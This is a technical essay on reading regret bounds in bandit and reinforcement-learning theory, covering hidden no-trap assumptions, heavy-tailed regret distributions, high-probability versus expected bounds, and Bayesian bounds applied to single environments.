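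Suppose the agent faces the ten levers of the earlier example and an eleventh that permanently breaks the machine, so that no lever pays anything again. The best lever pays 1 every time. An agent that pulls the eleventh lever in the first round loses 100 in the first episode. In every later episode $V^*$ and $V^{\pi_k}$ are both zero because the machine is already broken, so the agent's regret stays at 100. An agent that never pulls the eleventh lever and learns to use the others with a regret of 3,162 has more than thirty times as much regret. Under the ordinary definition, the first agent's regret is a million.

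Plaut and colleagues note that under such definitions an agent that enters Hell counts as successful, because all its actions are equally good from then on. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, make the same point about asymptotic optimality, a related standard that requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from its current position. They describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally".

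Papers don't always draw attention to this choice, and they use the word "regret" either way. Auer and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that Strehl and Littman, who designed a similar algorithm, measured regret along the path the learning algorithm takes, whereas they compare the algorithm with the optimal policy on the path that policy would take.

### Where the assumption appears in a theorem

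The assumption is often a single word or symbol in the statement of the theorem, or in the definitions before it.

| Wording | Meaning | What it implies about mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating | From any state, some policy leads to any other | The agent can always get back |
| Diameter $D$ | Expected length of the quickest route between the worst pair of states | Getting back takes about $D$ rounds at most |
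| Mixing time | Rounds until a policy's average reward comes close to its long-run value | If the theorem requires this of the best policy from every state, the effects of a mistake wear off |
| Episodic, or $K$ episodes of length $H$ | The agent returns to a starting state after every $H$ rounds | A mistake costs at most one episode |
| $V^*(s_k)$ in the regret, without resets | The comparator starts from the agent's current state | Later regret ignores the damage |

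Papers use the word "ergodic" differently. Auer and colleagues use it for MDPs in which every policy eventually reaches every state. Cohen and colleagues use it for MDPs in which a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, which Auer and colleagues call communicating. Both definitions exclude traps, but only the first implies that the agent will eventually get back to a state it has left, whatever policy it follows.

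"Reachable" is harder to interpret because it can mean reachable from the start or reachable from every other state. In the two-state example, the agent can get from $s_1$ to $s_2$ but not back. Every state is therefore reachable from the start, but the states are not mutually reachable. Requiring every state to be reachable from the start excludes only states that the agent could never enter, so it doesn't exclude traps.

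*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an agent that can hand decisions to an advisor who never enters traps. In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen confused reachability from the initial state with ergodicity. Cohen searched the post for "ergodic" and was surprised not to find it, then searched for "reachable" and found a line in one of the proofs. It assumes without loss of generality that all states are reachable from the initial state, since the others can be discarded. Cohen objected that this could leave only one state, and concluded that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs.

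It doesn't follow, because in the two-state example the line discards nothing and the trap stays in the model. If the agent started in a state it could never leave, such as $s_2$, only that state would remain, but the agent would have had no other states to lose. Kosoy's result does cover environments with traps, and it depends on the advisor to keep the agent out of them.

Cohen also put two question marks after the post's statement that standard regret bounds apply only in the episodic setting. The doubt was justified, because Auer and colleagues' theorem covers a single run without resets. Kosoy's 2019 paper more accurately describes most known bounds as either episodic or limited to environments without traps.

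*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Readers could miss this, the paper's first numbered assumption, because the title suggests that the algorithm can cope with traps and the abstract promises efficient learning in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. The theorem does not apply to the two-state example, because the agent there can't always return to its starting state.

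The environments in that paper are non-communicating because they include states that the agent can never enter. In the video game Breakout, for instance, a wall of bricks with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but a player who starts with a solid wall can't produce it. Designers often include such states by accident, so an algorithm that tolerates them is useful, but tolerating them has no bearing on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

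### Why optimism leads into traps

The algorithm of Auer and colleagues uses optimism in the face of uncertainty. At intervals, it works out which environments are consistent with the data so far, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. The agent does well if this guess is right, and if it is wrong, the agent earns less than expected and uses the new data to correct it. Upper-confidence-bound methods apply the same principle to bandits through their uncertainty bonus.

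The correction helps only if the agent can still act on it. Suppose that one of ten untried levers permanently breaks the machine. An upper-confidence-bound agent tries all ten in the first ten rounds, so it is certain to break the machine. An agent that pulls a lever at random each round has a 65% chance of breaking it in that time. The upper-confidence-bound agent does worse because it favors the levers it has the least data on.

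Optimism can cause problems even when the agent can't do any damage. Fruit and colleagues note that an optimistic agent assumes states it has never seen have the highest possible reward and that it has some chance of reaching them. If those states are unreachable, it may keep trying forever, with linear regret. Their algorithm stops considering a transition if enough tries of an action have failed to produce it. With ten states and ten actions, the threshold at round one million is about 100 tries. This prevents the wasted effort, but the agent still explores on the assumption that it can return from wherever it goes.

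Pessimism can also make an agent forgo reward, as the action with reward 0.5 showed. In *Curiosity*, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or be incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever. The agent has to keep trying every behaviour, because for each one there is a computable environment in which trying it once more would bring maximal reward from then on.

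### A chance of ruin that shrinks with the horizon

Some theorems guarantee sublinear regret in environments with traps, even though the agent always has some chance of entering one. Tom Everitt of DeepMind asked Kosoy how this was possible after Kosoy proposed Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, a setting in which the agent can leave any decision to an advisor. The advisor is a "soft maximiser", which chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability.

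Everitt reasoned that such an advisor will sometimes enter a trap, since no trap is infinitely bad. The agent relies on the advisor to avoid traps, so it has a positive chance of ending up in one. If it does, its regret is linear, so its expected regret should be linear too.

Kosoy replied that this is correct for a fixed policy. If a policy has a chance $p$ of entering a trap early on, and each round in the trap adds 1 to the regret, the expected regret is at least about $pT$, and the average per round never falls below about $p$. But in Kosoy's theorem, the agent and the advisor each have a family of policies, one for each horizon $T$. The chance of entering a trap can then be smaller for longer horizons. If it is $1/\sqrt{T}$, for example, the expected regret from the trap is about $T/\sqrt{T}=\sqrt{T}$, which is sublinear.

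| Horizon | Chance of a trap, fixed policy | Expected loss | Chance of a trap, policy chosen for the horizon | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 |

Everitt had already noted that this requires the advisor to become more careful as the loss from a trap grows. Kosoy illustrated the requirement with three actions, one that enters a trap, one that gives no reward and one that gives a reward of 1. Over a horizon of $T$ rounds, the agent consults the advisor in about $T^{2/3}$ of them, or 10,000 out of a million. The advisor's chance of choosing the trap must be smaller than about $e^{-T^{2/3}}$, which is $e^{-10{,}000}$ for a million rounds, again ignoring constants.

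No human advisor is that reliable. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the trap each time the agent asks, whatever the horizon. Over a million rounds, the agent asks 10,000 times and the total risk is about 1%. Over 100 million rounds, it asks about 215,000 times and the risk is about 19%. The chance of ruin grows with the horizon, and regret is no longer sublinear. Kosoy's later work replaces the soft maximiser with an advisor who never enters traps, which is simpler but still a strong assumption about a person.

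Everitt also wondered whether the agent should ask the advisor every time, since any risk of an infinite loss would outweigh any drawback of asking. Kosoy answered that losses in this framework are finite because rewards are bounded. The agent can accept a risk of entering a trap as long as that risk goes to zero as the horizon grows. Asking every time would also sacrifice a lot of reward, because the advisor in the example often chooses the action that earns none and is guaranteed only about half the possible total.

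A sublinear bound that covers traps therefore still allows some chance of ruin. Suppose such a theorem gave the same bound as in the running example, 3,162 over a million rounds. An agent that enters a trap in the first round with a probability of 0.3162%, and otherwise plays perfectly, has an expected regret of exactly 3,162. The bound thus permits about a 0.3% chance of losing everything. If developers ran 1,000 independent copies of this agent, about three would enter the trap.

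A regret bound of $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ actions over $T$ rounds permits a $\sqrt{K/T}$ chance of an irreversible mistake. With ten actions, reducing that chance to one in a million takes ten trillion rounds.

These figures are for a trap in the first round. A later trap adds less regret, so the bound permits a higher chance of one. Halfway through the million rounds the permitted chance is about 0.6%, and with 3,162 rounds to go it is 100%. In the last round, the comparator itself would enter a trap for a slightly higher reward, because its total excludes everything after round $T$.

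## Check whether the bound limits the average run or the bad runs

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions a million times. One action's average reward is 0.5 lower than the other's, and a theorem limits the agent's expected regret to 50. The agent then makes at most 100 wrong choices per run on average. A run with only wrong choices would have a regret of 500,000, and the theorem limits the frequency of such runs only indirectly.

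From here on, the regret of a single run means $R=\sum_i \Delta_i N_i(T)$, where $\Delta_i$ is how much less reward action $i$ gives on average than the best action, and $N_i(T)$ is the number of times the agent chose it. This leaves out chance variation in the individual rewards. $R$ is never negative, and its mean is still the expected regret.

### Markov's inequality

Runs with a regret of at least $x$ add at least $x$ times their probability to the mean, and the other runs can't subtract anything. So

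$$P(R \ge x) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{x}.$$

By Markov's inequality, if expected regret is 50, at most 10% of runs can lose 500 or more, at most 1% can lose 5,000 or more, and at most one in 10,000 can lose the full 500,000. In general, regret stays below $\mathbb{E}[R]/\delta$ in all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs. For the ten levers, with their bound of 3,162, this puts no limit on the worst 0.3% of runs, which matches the chance of ruin calculated earlier.

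An imaginary agent that loses everything in one run out of 10,000 and nothing in the others would have an expected regret of exactly 50, so nobody can tighten the inequality without knowing more about the algorithm. Many real algorithms do not behave much better than this, and those with the lowest expected regret are among the worst.

### The price of the best expected regret

Lai and Robbins proved that expected regret grows at least logarithmically, and they also found the smallest possible constant in front of the logarithm. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and a gap of 0.5, this constant gives an expected regret of about 55 after a million rounds, close to the 50 assumed above. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2023) study algorithms that reach this constant and call them optimized. Two well-known ones are KL-UCB, a refined upper-confidence-bound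 method, and Thompson sampling, which draws an average reward for each action from a probability distribution updated on the rewards so far, then plays the action with the highest draw.

Most runs of such an algorithm are unremarkable. In this example the regret is typically 55, give or take about 21. If the whole distribution were a bell curve of that width, nobody would ever see a regret of 1,000. But Fan and Glynn prove that for many kinds of reward, including normal ones,

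$$P(R > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for all $x$ from any small power of $T$ up to almost the largest possible loss. The sign $\approx$ is weak here. It means that $\log P(R>x)/\log x$ approaches $-1$ as $T$ grows, which fixes the exponent but leaves room for factors that could make the true probability many times larger or smaller than $1/x$. On the other hand, the result holds in every bandit of the class, so it isn't about a few contrived cases.

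Under a $1/x$ law, a loss ten times as large is only ten times as rare, so losses between 10,000 and 100,000 contribute about as much to expected regret as losses between 100 and 1,000. Any heavier tail would raise expected regret above the logarithmic rate, so these algorithms have nearly the heaviest tail possible with logarithmic expected regret.

The problem is clearer in the average of $R^2$ than in the average of $R$. Runs that lose an amount of order $T$ have a probability of order $1/T$, so they alone contribute about $T^2 \times 1/T = T$ to the average of $R^2$. If all runs stayed near the mean, that average would grow only like $(\log T)^2$. Fan and Glynn show that the average of $R^p$ grows roughly at least as fast as $T^{p-1}$ for any $p$ above 1. The logarithmic bound therefore gives no useful guarantee to a developer who weights large losses even slightly more than proportionally.

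### How the agent comes to drop the best action

An agent can go wrong by overrating the worse action or by underrating the better one. Overrating corrects itself because the agent keeps playing the action and collecting data on it. For the error to last a million rounds, the action would have to give unusually high rewards in about a million rounds. The agent tries an underrated action only about $\log T$ more times, so a short run of bad luck is enough to keep it underrated.

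We can estimate the chance of this for the two actions above. Suppose the better action's average so far lies a distance $D$ below the true average of the worse one, and therefore $D+0.5$ below its own true average. An upper-confidence-bound agent stops returning to it after about $n = 2\ln T/D^2$ tries. The chance that $n$ rewards average so far below their true mean is about

$$e^{-n(D+0.5)^2/2} = T^{-(1+0.5/D)^2}.$$

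For $D=1$ the exponent is $-2.25$, and for $D=5$ it is $-1.21$. It approaches $-1$ as $D$ grows, so a large loss is more likely to come from a terrible first impression than from a long mediocre spell. After a million rounds, $D=5$ corresponds to about one try, and the estimate is roughly one in 20 million. The $1/x$ law would put the figure closer to one in 500,000, so it overstates the danger at this horizon. With a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the estimate rises to close to one in two million.

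To get stuck on the third-best action, the agent has to be unlucky with both of the better ones, and under the same conditions the chance of this falls like $1/x^2$. For the tenth-best it falls like $1/x^9$. An optimized algorithm is therefore far more likely to settle on the second-best treatment than on the worst one, although it still tries every treatment along the way.

### Discrimination equivalence

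In the calculation above, the exponent reached $-1$ because rewards could be arbitrarily low. The result is different if every reward is either 1 for success or 0 for failure. Suppose the better action succeeds 90% of the time and the worse one 40%. The better action's worst possible record is an unbroken run of failures. KL-UCB stops choosing it for the rest of the million rounds only when even an action that succeeds 40% of the time would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing that often. This takes about 27 failures, since $0.6^{27}$ is about one in a million. The chance that the better action fails 27 times in a row is $0.1^{27}$, or $10^{-27}$.

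Fan and Glynn express the difference as a ratio. Write $d(z,\mu)$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence each reward gives, on average, against a mean of $\mu$ when the rewards really have a mean of $z$. The tail exponent for KL-UCB in a two-action bandit is then minus the smallest value of

$$\frac{d(z,\mu_1)}{d(z,\mu_2)}$$

over all means $z$ below $\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ belongs to the better action and $\mu_2$ to the worse. The numerator measures how unlucky a misleading record is, and the denominator how quickly it convinces the agent. If the ratio can get arbitrarily close to 1 for every pair of means, the class is *discrimination equivalent* and the $1/x$ law holds. For rewards of 0 or 1, the smallest ratio is $\ln(1-\mu_1)/\ln(1-\mu_2)$, about 4.5 in the example, so $P(R>x)$ falls roughly like $x^{-4.5}$.

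Bounding the rewards does not by itself solve the problem. It also matters whether the agent has a positive probability of getting exactly the lowest reward. Fan and Glynn show that a family of distributions built from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ is discrimination equivalent. Rewards in that family can come arbitrarily close to 0, and a series of rewards extremely close to 0 is almost equally surprising from a good action and from a bad one. Even with rewards of 0 or 1, the exponent approaches $-1$ as the two actions become more alike. For payout rates of 51% and 50% it is $-1.03$, although the agent then loses at most 10,000 in a million rounds.

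These results cover families in which the mean determines the whole distribution. Panda and Agrawal extend the upper bounds to an algorithm that needs much weaker assumptions, such as a known interval containing the rewards or a known bound on the average size of some power of them. They prove that the tail is no heavier than $1/x$ for the second-best action and $1/x^{i-1}$ for the $i$-th best. Markov's inequality already gives the same exponent for very large losses from the second-best action, so their bound improves on it only for smaller losses or worse actions.

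Panda and Agrawal also show that neither of these broad classes is discrimination equivalent, using pairs of 0-or-1 distributions as a counterexample for bounded rewards. The true tail may therefore be lighter than their bound, and how much lighter is still unknown. They prove that the exponent matches the lower bound in only one case, when rewards come from a known finite list of values, such as a five-point rating.

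### A small error about the noise

An optimized algorithm must be designed for the correct level of noise in the rewards. Fan and Glynn consider KL-UCB designed for normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$ when the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. The tail exponent becomes $-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$. The table gives the consequences over a million rounds for an algorithm designed for a variance of 1, ignoring constants.

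| True variance | Tail exponent | Chance of a loss proportional to the horizon | Resulting expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 in a million | grows like $\log T$ |
| 1.5 | −0.67 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 3% | about 32,000 |

If the true variance is even slightly higher than assumed, the algorithm gives too much weight to a short unlucky record. Expected regret then grows like a power of $T$, so the logarithmic bound fails and regret is poorly controlled on average as well as in the tail.

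Rewards that depend on earlier rewards have the same effect, even when the algorithm assumes the correct variance. Suppose the best action succeeds 80% of the time and the second-best 70%. With independent rewards of 0 or 1, the exponent is $-1.34$. If the best action instead succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% of the time after a failure, its long-run success rate is still 80%, but its failures cluster. This removes the protection that 0-or-1 rewards gave and raises the exponent to $-0.58$.

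Fan and Glynn checked these predictions in simulations. They first tested KL-UCB on two actions with normally distributed rewards, a gap of 0.1 between the means, and true variances from 1 to 4. They measured how often it chose the worse action in at least 80% of rounds, and the exponents approached the predicted values. For 0-or-1 rewards, they compared payout rates of 47.5%, 50% and 52.5% with one of 40%, over horizons of 3,400 to 10,000 rounds. The exponents settled near $-1.26$, $-1.36$ and $-1.46$, as predicted. The theory is therefore informative at horizons that real experiments reach, at least when the gap is small.

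### Exploring more to make disasters rarer

The same paper's remedy is to explore more. The modified algorithm divides the divergence in KL-UCB by $1+b$, so it explores $(1+b)$ times as much before it drops an action. The tail exponent becomes $-(1+b)$ or lower. Expected regret also rises by a factor of $1+b$, and Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can get such a tail throughout the class with lower expected regret.

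With $b=1$, expected regret in the first example rises from 55 to about 110, while the chance of a loss of order $T$ falls from order $1/T$ to order $1/T^2$. Over a million rounds, that is roughly one in a trillion instead of one in a million. For someone who fears large total losses, the trade is worth making. The margin $b$ also protects against misjudged noise, since expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most $1+b$ times the assumed one. But if the true variance is twice the assumed one, $b=1$ leaves no margin, and the chance of a loss of order $T$ is again of order $1/T$.

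Even a $1/x^2$ tail is heavy compared with a bell curve's. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) set a stricter standard in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, calling a policy light-tailed if its chance of regret proportional to $T$ falls like $e^{-cT^\beta}$ for some positive $c$ and $\beta$. No policy can meet this standard if its expected regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ in each fixed bandit, so no algorithm with logarithmic regret is light-tailed. A light-tailed policy can still achieve the worst-case rate of $\sqrt{T}$.

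Their policy changes only the uncertainty bonus. A standard bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$ after $n$ tries of an action, and theirs is proportional to $\sqrt{T\ln T}/n$. Their bonus is far larger at first, so with two actions the agent alternates between them for about the first $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, whatever rewards it gets. It also shrinks faster with each try, so the agent explores less later. An unlucky start no longer matters much, because the agent collects enough data to outweigh it before judging an action.

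Simchi-Levi and colleagues refine the bonus for problems with several actions and prove that the chance of a regret above $x$ is roughly $e^{-cx/\sqrt{KT}}$. With two actions, noise of variance 1, a million rounds and the tuning parameter set to 1, the chance of a regret of 500,000 is below $10^{-28}$ by their full formula. However, regret is higher in ordinary runs. With a gap of 0.5, the agent tries the worse action about 5,300 times, compared with 110 for a standard algorithm, and its typical regret is about 2,600 instead of 55.

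The simulations used two actions that paid 0.2 and 0.8 on average, with noise of variance 1, over 500 rounds and 5,000 runs. Always choosing the better action would earn 400 on average. With a small exploration bonus, the standard upper-confidence-bound method averaged 350, and a noticeable share of its runs earned only about 100, which is what always choosing the worse action would earn on average. The new method averaged 393 with the same tuning value and had almost no such runs. The standard method reached 390 with a larger bonus, so its lower average was partly due to poor tuning. With four actions and the largest tuning value, the new method explored too much and earned 310, compared with 369 for the standard method.

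A designer can also choose a point between these extremes. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) shows that if expected regret in a fixed bandit grows like $T^\beta$ over $T$ rounds, the lowest achievable chance of a large loss is about $e^{-T^\beta}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $\beta=1/4$ and a million rounds give an expected regret of about 32 and a chance of a large loss of about $e^{-32}$. Achieving this requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Otherwise the chance of losing more than $x$ is about $e^{-x^\beta}$, which for $x=10{,}000$ is $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000.

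All these methods make large total regret rarer by trying inferior actions more often. This protects against settling on a bad action, but it is the wrong approach if a single try can be disastrous. Doubling the exploration of an upper-confidence-bound agent raises the number of times it tries an action with the maximum gap of 1 from 28 to about 55 in a million rounds.

### What δ leaves out

A high-probability bound does not limit regret in the fraction $\delta$ of runs that it excludes. In the ten-lever example with $\delta=0.01$, one run in a hundred could lose the full million, which would add 10,000 to expected regret, more than the bound of about 8,300 that covers the other ninety-nine.

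The earlier conversion to an expected bound, $B_\delta + \delta T$, treats every excluded run as a total loss. The next table applies this conversion to the bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log(K/\delta)}$, ignoring constants, for $K = 10$ actions and $T = 10^6$ rounds.

| $\delta$ | Bound on the other runs | Most the excluded runs can add | Implied bound on expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,786 | 100,000 | 106,786 |
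| 1% | 8,311 | 10,000 | 18,311 |
| 0.1% | 9,597 | 1,000 | 10,597 |
| 1 in a million | 12,696 | 1 | 12,697 |

The last row shows why theorists often set $\delta$ near $1/T$. They do this to get the bound they want on expected total regret, not to set an acceptable level of risk. With only 100 rounds, $\delta=1/T$ means the bound can fail in up to one run in a hundred.

Another limitation is that the designer often has to choose $\delta$ in advance and build it into the uncertainty bonus. A theorem that begins "for any $\delta$" may therefore describe a different algorithm for each $\delta$. An agent built for $\delta=0.01$ has a guarantee for 99% of its runs, and the one-in-a-million row of the table does not apply to it. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) describes this kind of guarantee as characterizing the regret distribution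 at a single point.

Some algorithms have guarantees that hold for every $\delta$ at once. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove one for their policy and cite an older one for adversarial bandits, where EXP3-IX has a bound of order $\sqrt{KT}\ln(K/\delta)/\sqrt{\ln K}$. For ten actions and a million rounds, that expression is about 14,400 at $\delta=0.01$ and 33,600 at $\delta=10^{-6}$, compared with 8,300 and 12,700 for algorithms built for those values. Khodadadian and Moharrami prove a comparable result for MDPs with resets. Their bonus contains a power of the number of episodes instead of the usual logarithm. A larger power gives a lighter tail but higher expected regret, much as in bandits.

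### Better routes from the mean to the tail

Applying Markov's inequality to regret $R$ turns an expected bound into one that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, but multiplies the bound by $1/\delta$. Applying it to $R^2$ gives a factor of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, and applying it to an exponential gives only a logarithm, because if a quantity $U$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^U]\le 1$, then $U$ exceeds $\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. For $\delta=10^{-6}$, these factors are a million, a thousand and about 14. Each smaller factor requires a stronger proof, because we first have to bound the average of $R^2$ or of the exponential.

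Li, Zhao and Gu (2026), in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, took the third route. Their algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling that gives extra weight to hypotheses promising high rewards, and it previously had only expected bounds. When rewards depend linearly on $d$ known features of a situation and an action, they obtain a bound of order

$$d\sqrt{T}\log(2T) + \sqrt{T}\log(1/\delta).$$

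With ten features and a million rounds, the first term is about 145,000, ignoring constants. Extending the bound to all but one run in a million adds about 14,000, or about a tenth. The algorithm thus gained a good guarantee about rare runs, where it had no useful one before, without any change in its behavior. A missing high-probability bound may mean only that nobody has proved one yet.

In other cases, a logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$ is impossible. In *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, Takeno and Iwazaki (2026) study ordinary Thompson sampling for problems where an agent searches for the best input to an unknown function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. They construct a two-action problem in which regret reaches $T/2$ with probability at least $c_1/T^{17}$, for a constant $c_1$. This lower bound shrinks too slowly as $T$ grows for a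 general regret bound of order $\log(1/\delta)$ to hold. But for a million rounds it is $10^{-102}$ times a constant, and they rightly call the limitation purely theoretical. They also bound the average of $R^2$, which gives the factor of $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. Their probabilities include the random draw of the function from a prior, so they don't apply to each function separately.

### Many copies

A failure probability that seems small for one agent may not be small for a product that runs many copies of it. If $n$ independent copies each exceed their regret bound with probability $\delta$, the chance that at least one does so is $1-(1-\delta)^n$.

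| Copies | $\delta$ = 1% | $\delta$ = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any failure among $n$ copies below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to set $\delta$ to at most $\varepsilon/n$ for each copy. For a million copies and $\varepsilon=1\%$, this means one in 100 million. If the high-probability theorem has been proved, the bound for each copy in the ten-lever example is then about 14,400, less than twice the bound for $\delta=0.01$. With only the expected bound of 3,162 and Markov's inequality, the bound for each copy would be 316 billion, which is uninformative because no copy can lose more than a million.

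The rule $\delta=\varepsilon/n$ holds even if the copies aren't independent, but the table assumes they are. Copies of one system may share training data, random seeds or a wrong assumption about the noise. In the extreme case they all fail together, and the chance of any failure is only $\delta$ however many copies there are. The expected number of failures is still $\delta n$. With a million copies and $\delta=0.01$, there is then a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that they all do.

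## Turn a Bayesian bound into a statement about one environment

A Bayesian bound limits regret averaged over all the environments in a prior, but the agent acts in only one of them. Its regret there may be far higher than the average. How much higher depends mainly on the weight the prior gives that environment.

### Divide by the prior weight

Bayesian regret is the sum $\sum_\nu Q(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[R_T]$. If the comparator is the best policy for each environment, no term is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. For an environment with prior weight $p$, this means

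$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[R_T] \le \frac{\text{Bayesian regret}}{p}.$$

This is Markov's inequality again, with environments in place of runs. The table applies it to a Bayesian bound of 3,162 over a million rounds.

| Prior weight of the environment | Bound on expected regret there |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6,325 |
| 20% | 15,811 |
| 10% | 31,623 |
| 1% | 316,228 |
| 0.3162% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,162,278 |

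If a robot will work with one of three known machines, and the prior gives the least likely one a weight of 20%, the bound limits the loss to 1.6% of the possible reward whichever machine it is. Below a weight of about 0.3%, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the total possible reward of a million, which is the most the agent can lose.

The bound this division gives can't be tightened in general. In Kosoy's two environments, where one action is safe and the other leads into a trap, suppose the prior gives 99.7% to the environment where $a$ is safe and 0.3% to the one where $b$ is safe. An agent that always starts with $a$ has a Bayesian regret of 3,000, and no policy does better. In the environment where $b$ is safe, that agent loses the full million, which is exactly $3{,}000/0.003$.

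With $N$ equally likely environments, dividing by an environment's prior weight multiplies the bound by $N$. Such a factor also appears in Kosoy's theorem about agents with a mentor. A continuous prior, such as a uniform distribution over payout rates, gives each single environment zero weight, so the argument works only for groups of environments. If the environments in which lever 7 is best have a combined weight of 5%, the agent's average regret across that group is at most 63,246.

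Some high-probability bounds, such as Takeno and Iwazaki's, count the draw of the environment from the prior as part of the randomness. If such a bound fails with probability at most $\delta$ overall, it can fail with probability up to $\delta/p$ in an environment with prior probability $p$. For example, a bound with a 1% failure probability overall could fail in every run in an environment with a prior probability of 1%.

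All of this requires a comparator that the agent can't beat. If the agent can beat it, negative regret in some environments can hide large losses in others. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) proves that for some priors, Thompson sampling has regret proportional to $T$ a constant fraction of the time, offset by negative regret of the same order.

### Why the limit theorem gives no number

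*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post by David Matolcsi, contains a theorem that seems to remove the problem. The theorem assumes a countable class of environments and a prior that gives each one positive weight. For a family of policies, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, Bayesian regret goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 if and only if regret goes to zero in each environment. Regret here is on a per-round scale, so it can't exceed the largest loss in one round.

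One direction of the proof follows from dividing Bayesian regret by $p$, the weight of the environment. Since $p$ is fixed, the quotient goes to zero if Bayesian regret does.

For the other direction, given any small $\varepsilon$, we can pick finitely many environments so that the rest have a combined weight below $\varepsilon$. The rest then add at most about $\varepsilon$ to the Bayesian regret, even if the agent loses everything in them. The environments we picked all have regret below $\varepsilon$ once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

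A developer can't learn from either half how close to 1 is close enough. If the prior halves the weight with each environment on the list, then with ten actions and a million rounds, a Bayesian bound of $\sqrt{KT}$ is informative only for the first eight environments. In general, the bound is informative for an environment with prior weight $p$ only when $T$ exceeds $K/p^2$, which for the twentieth environment is about 11 trillion rounds. If the weight instead halves with each bit needed to describe an environment, one that takes 1,000 bits, about as much as a short sentence, requires a number of rounds with more than 600 digits.

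The theorem still implies that if any family of policies learns the class, the policies that minimise Bayesian regret learn it too. It also shows that Bayesian averaging doesn't solve the problem of traps. In Kosoy's two environments, no family of policies brings regret to zero in both, so Bayesian regret per round can't go to zero under any prior that gives both some weight.

### What "for any prior" means

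Many Bayesian bounds concern Thompson sampling. This algorithm starts with a prior over environments and updates it as data arrive. In each round, it draws one environment from the updated distribution and plays the action that is best in that environment. The probability that it plays an action therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that the action is best.

Russo and Van Roy proved that for any prior, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling over $n$ rounds is at most $5\sqrt{nK\log n}$. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, removed the logarithm and obtained a bound of $14\sqrt{nK}$. For ten actions and a million rounds, the two bounds are about 58,800 and 44,300. With the constant included, the newer bound is uninformative for any environment with a prior weight below 4.4%.

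In the theorem, the prior the algorithm starts from is also the prior over which regret is averaged. The proof uses the fact that, given the data, the environment the algorithm draws has the same distribution as the true one. This holds only if the true environment came from the algorithm's prior. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee low regret whatever prior the designer chooses, though "for any prior" is easy to read that way. Bubeck and Liu note that Russo and Van Roy's result limits only the average over the prior, not the regret in individual environments.

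Kosoy's two environments show how far the expected regret in one environment can exceed the Bayesian regret. If the prior gives the first environment a weight of $q$, Thompson sampling starts with $a$ with probability $q$. Its expected regret is $(1-q)T$ in the first environment and $qT$ in the second, so its Bayesian regret is $2q(1-q)T$. Over a million rounds, this is at most 500,000 for any prior. With $q = 99.9\%$, the Bayesian regret is only 1,998, but the expected regret in the second environment is 999,000.

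A "for any prior" bound does imply something about the worst case. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) gives a simple version of the minimax theorem behind this:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[R_T(\pi)] \;=\; \max_{Q}\min_{\pi}\sum_\nu Q(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[R_T(\pi)].$$

On the left, we choose a policy $\pi$ and then face the environment that is worst for it. On the right, we see the prior before choosing the policy. The two values are equal under mild conditions. Thompson sampling's guarantee bounds the right-hand side, so some algorithm has expected regret of at most $14\sqrt{nK}$ in every environment. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) uses this kind of argument to prove that good algorithms exist.

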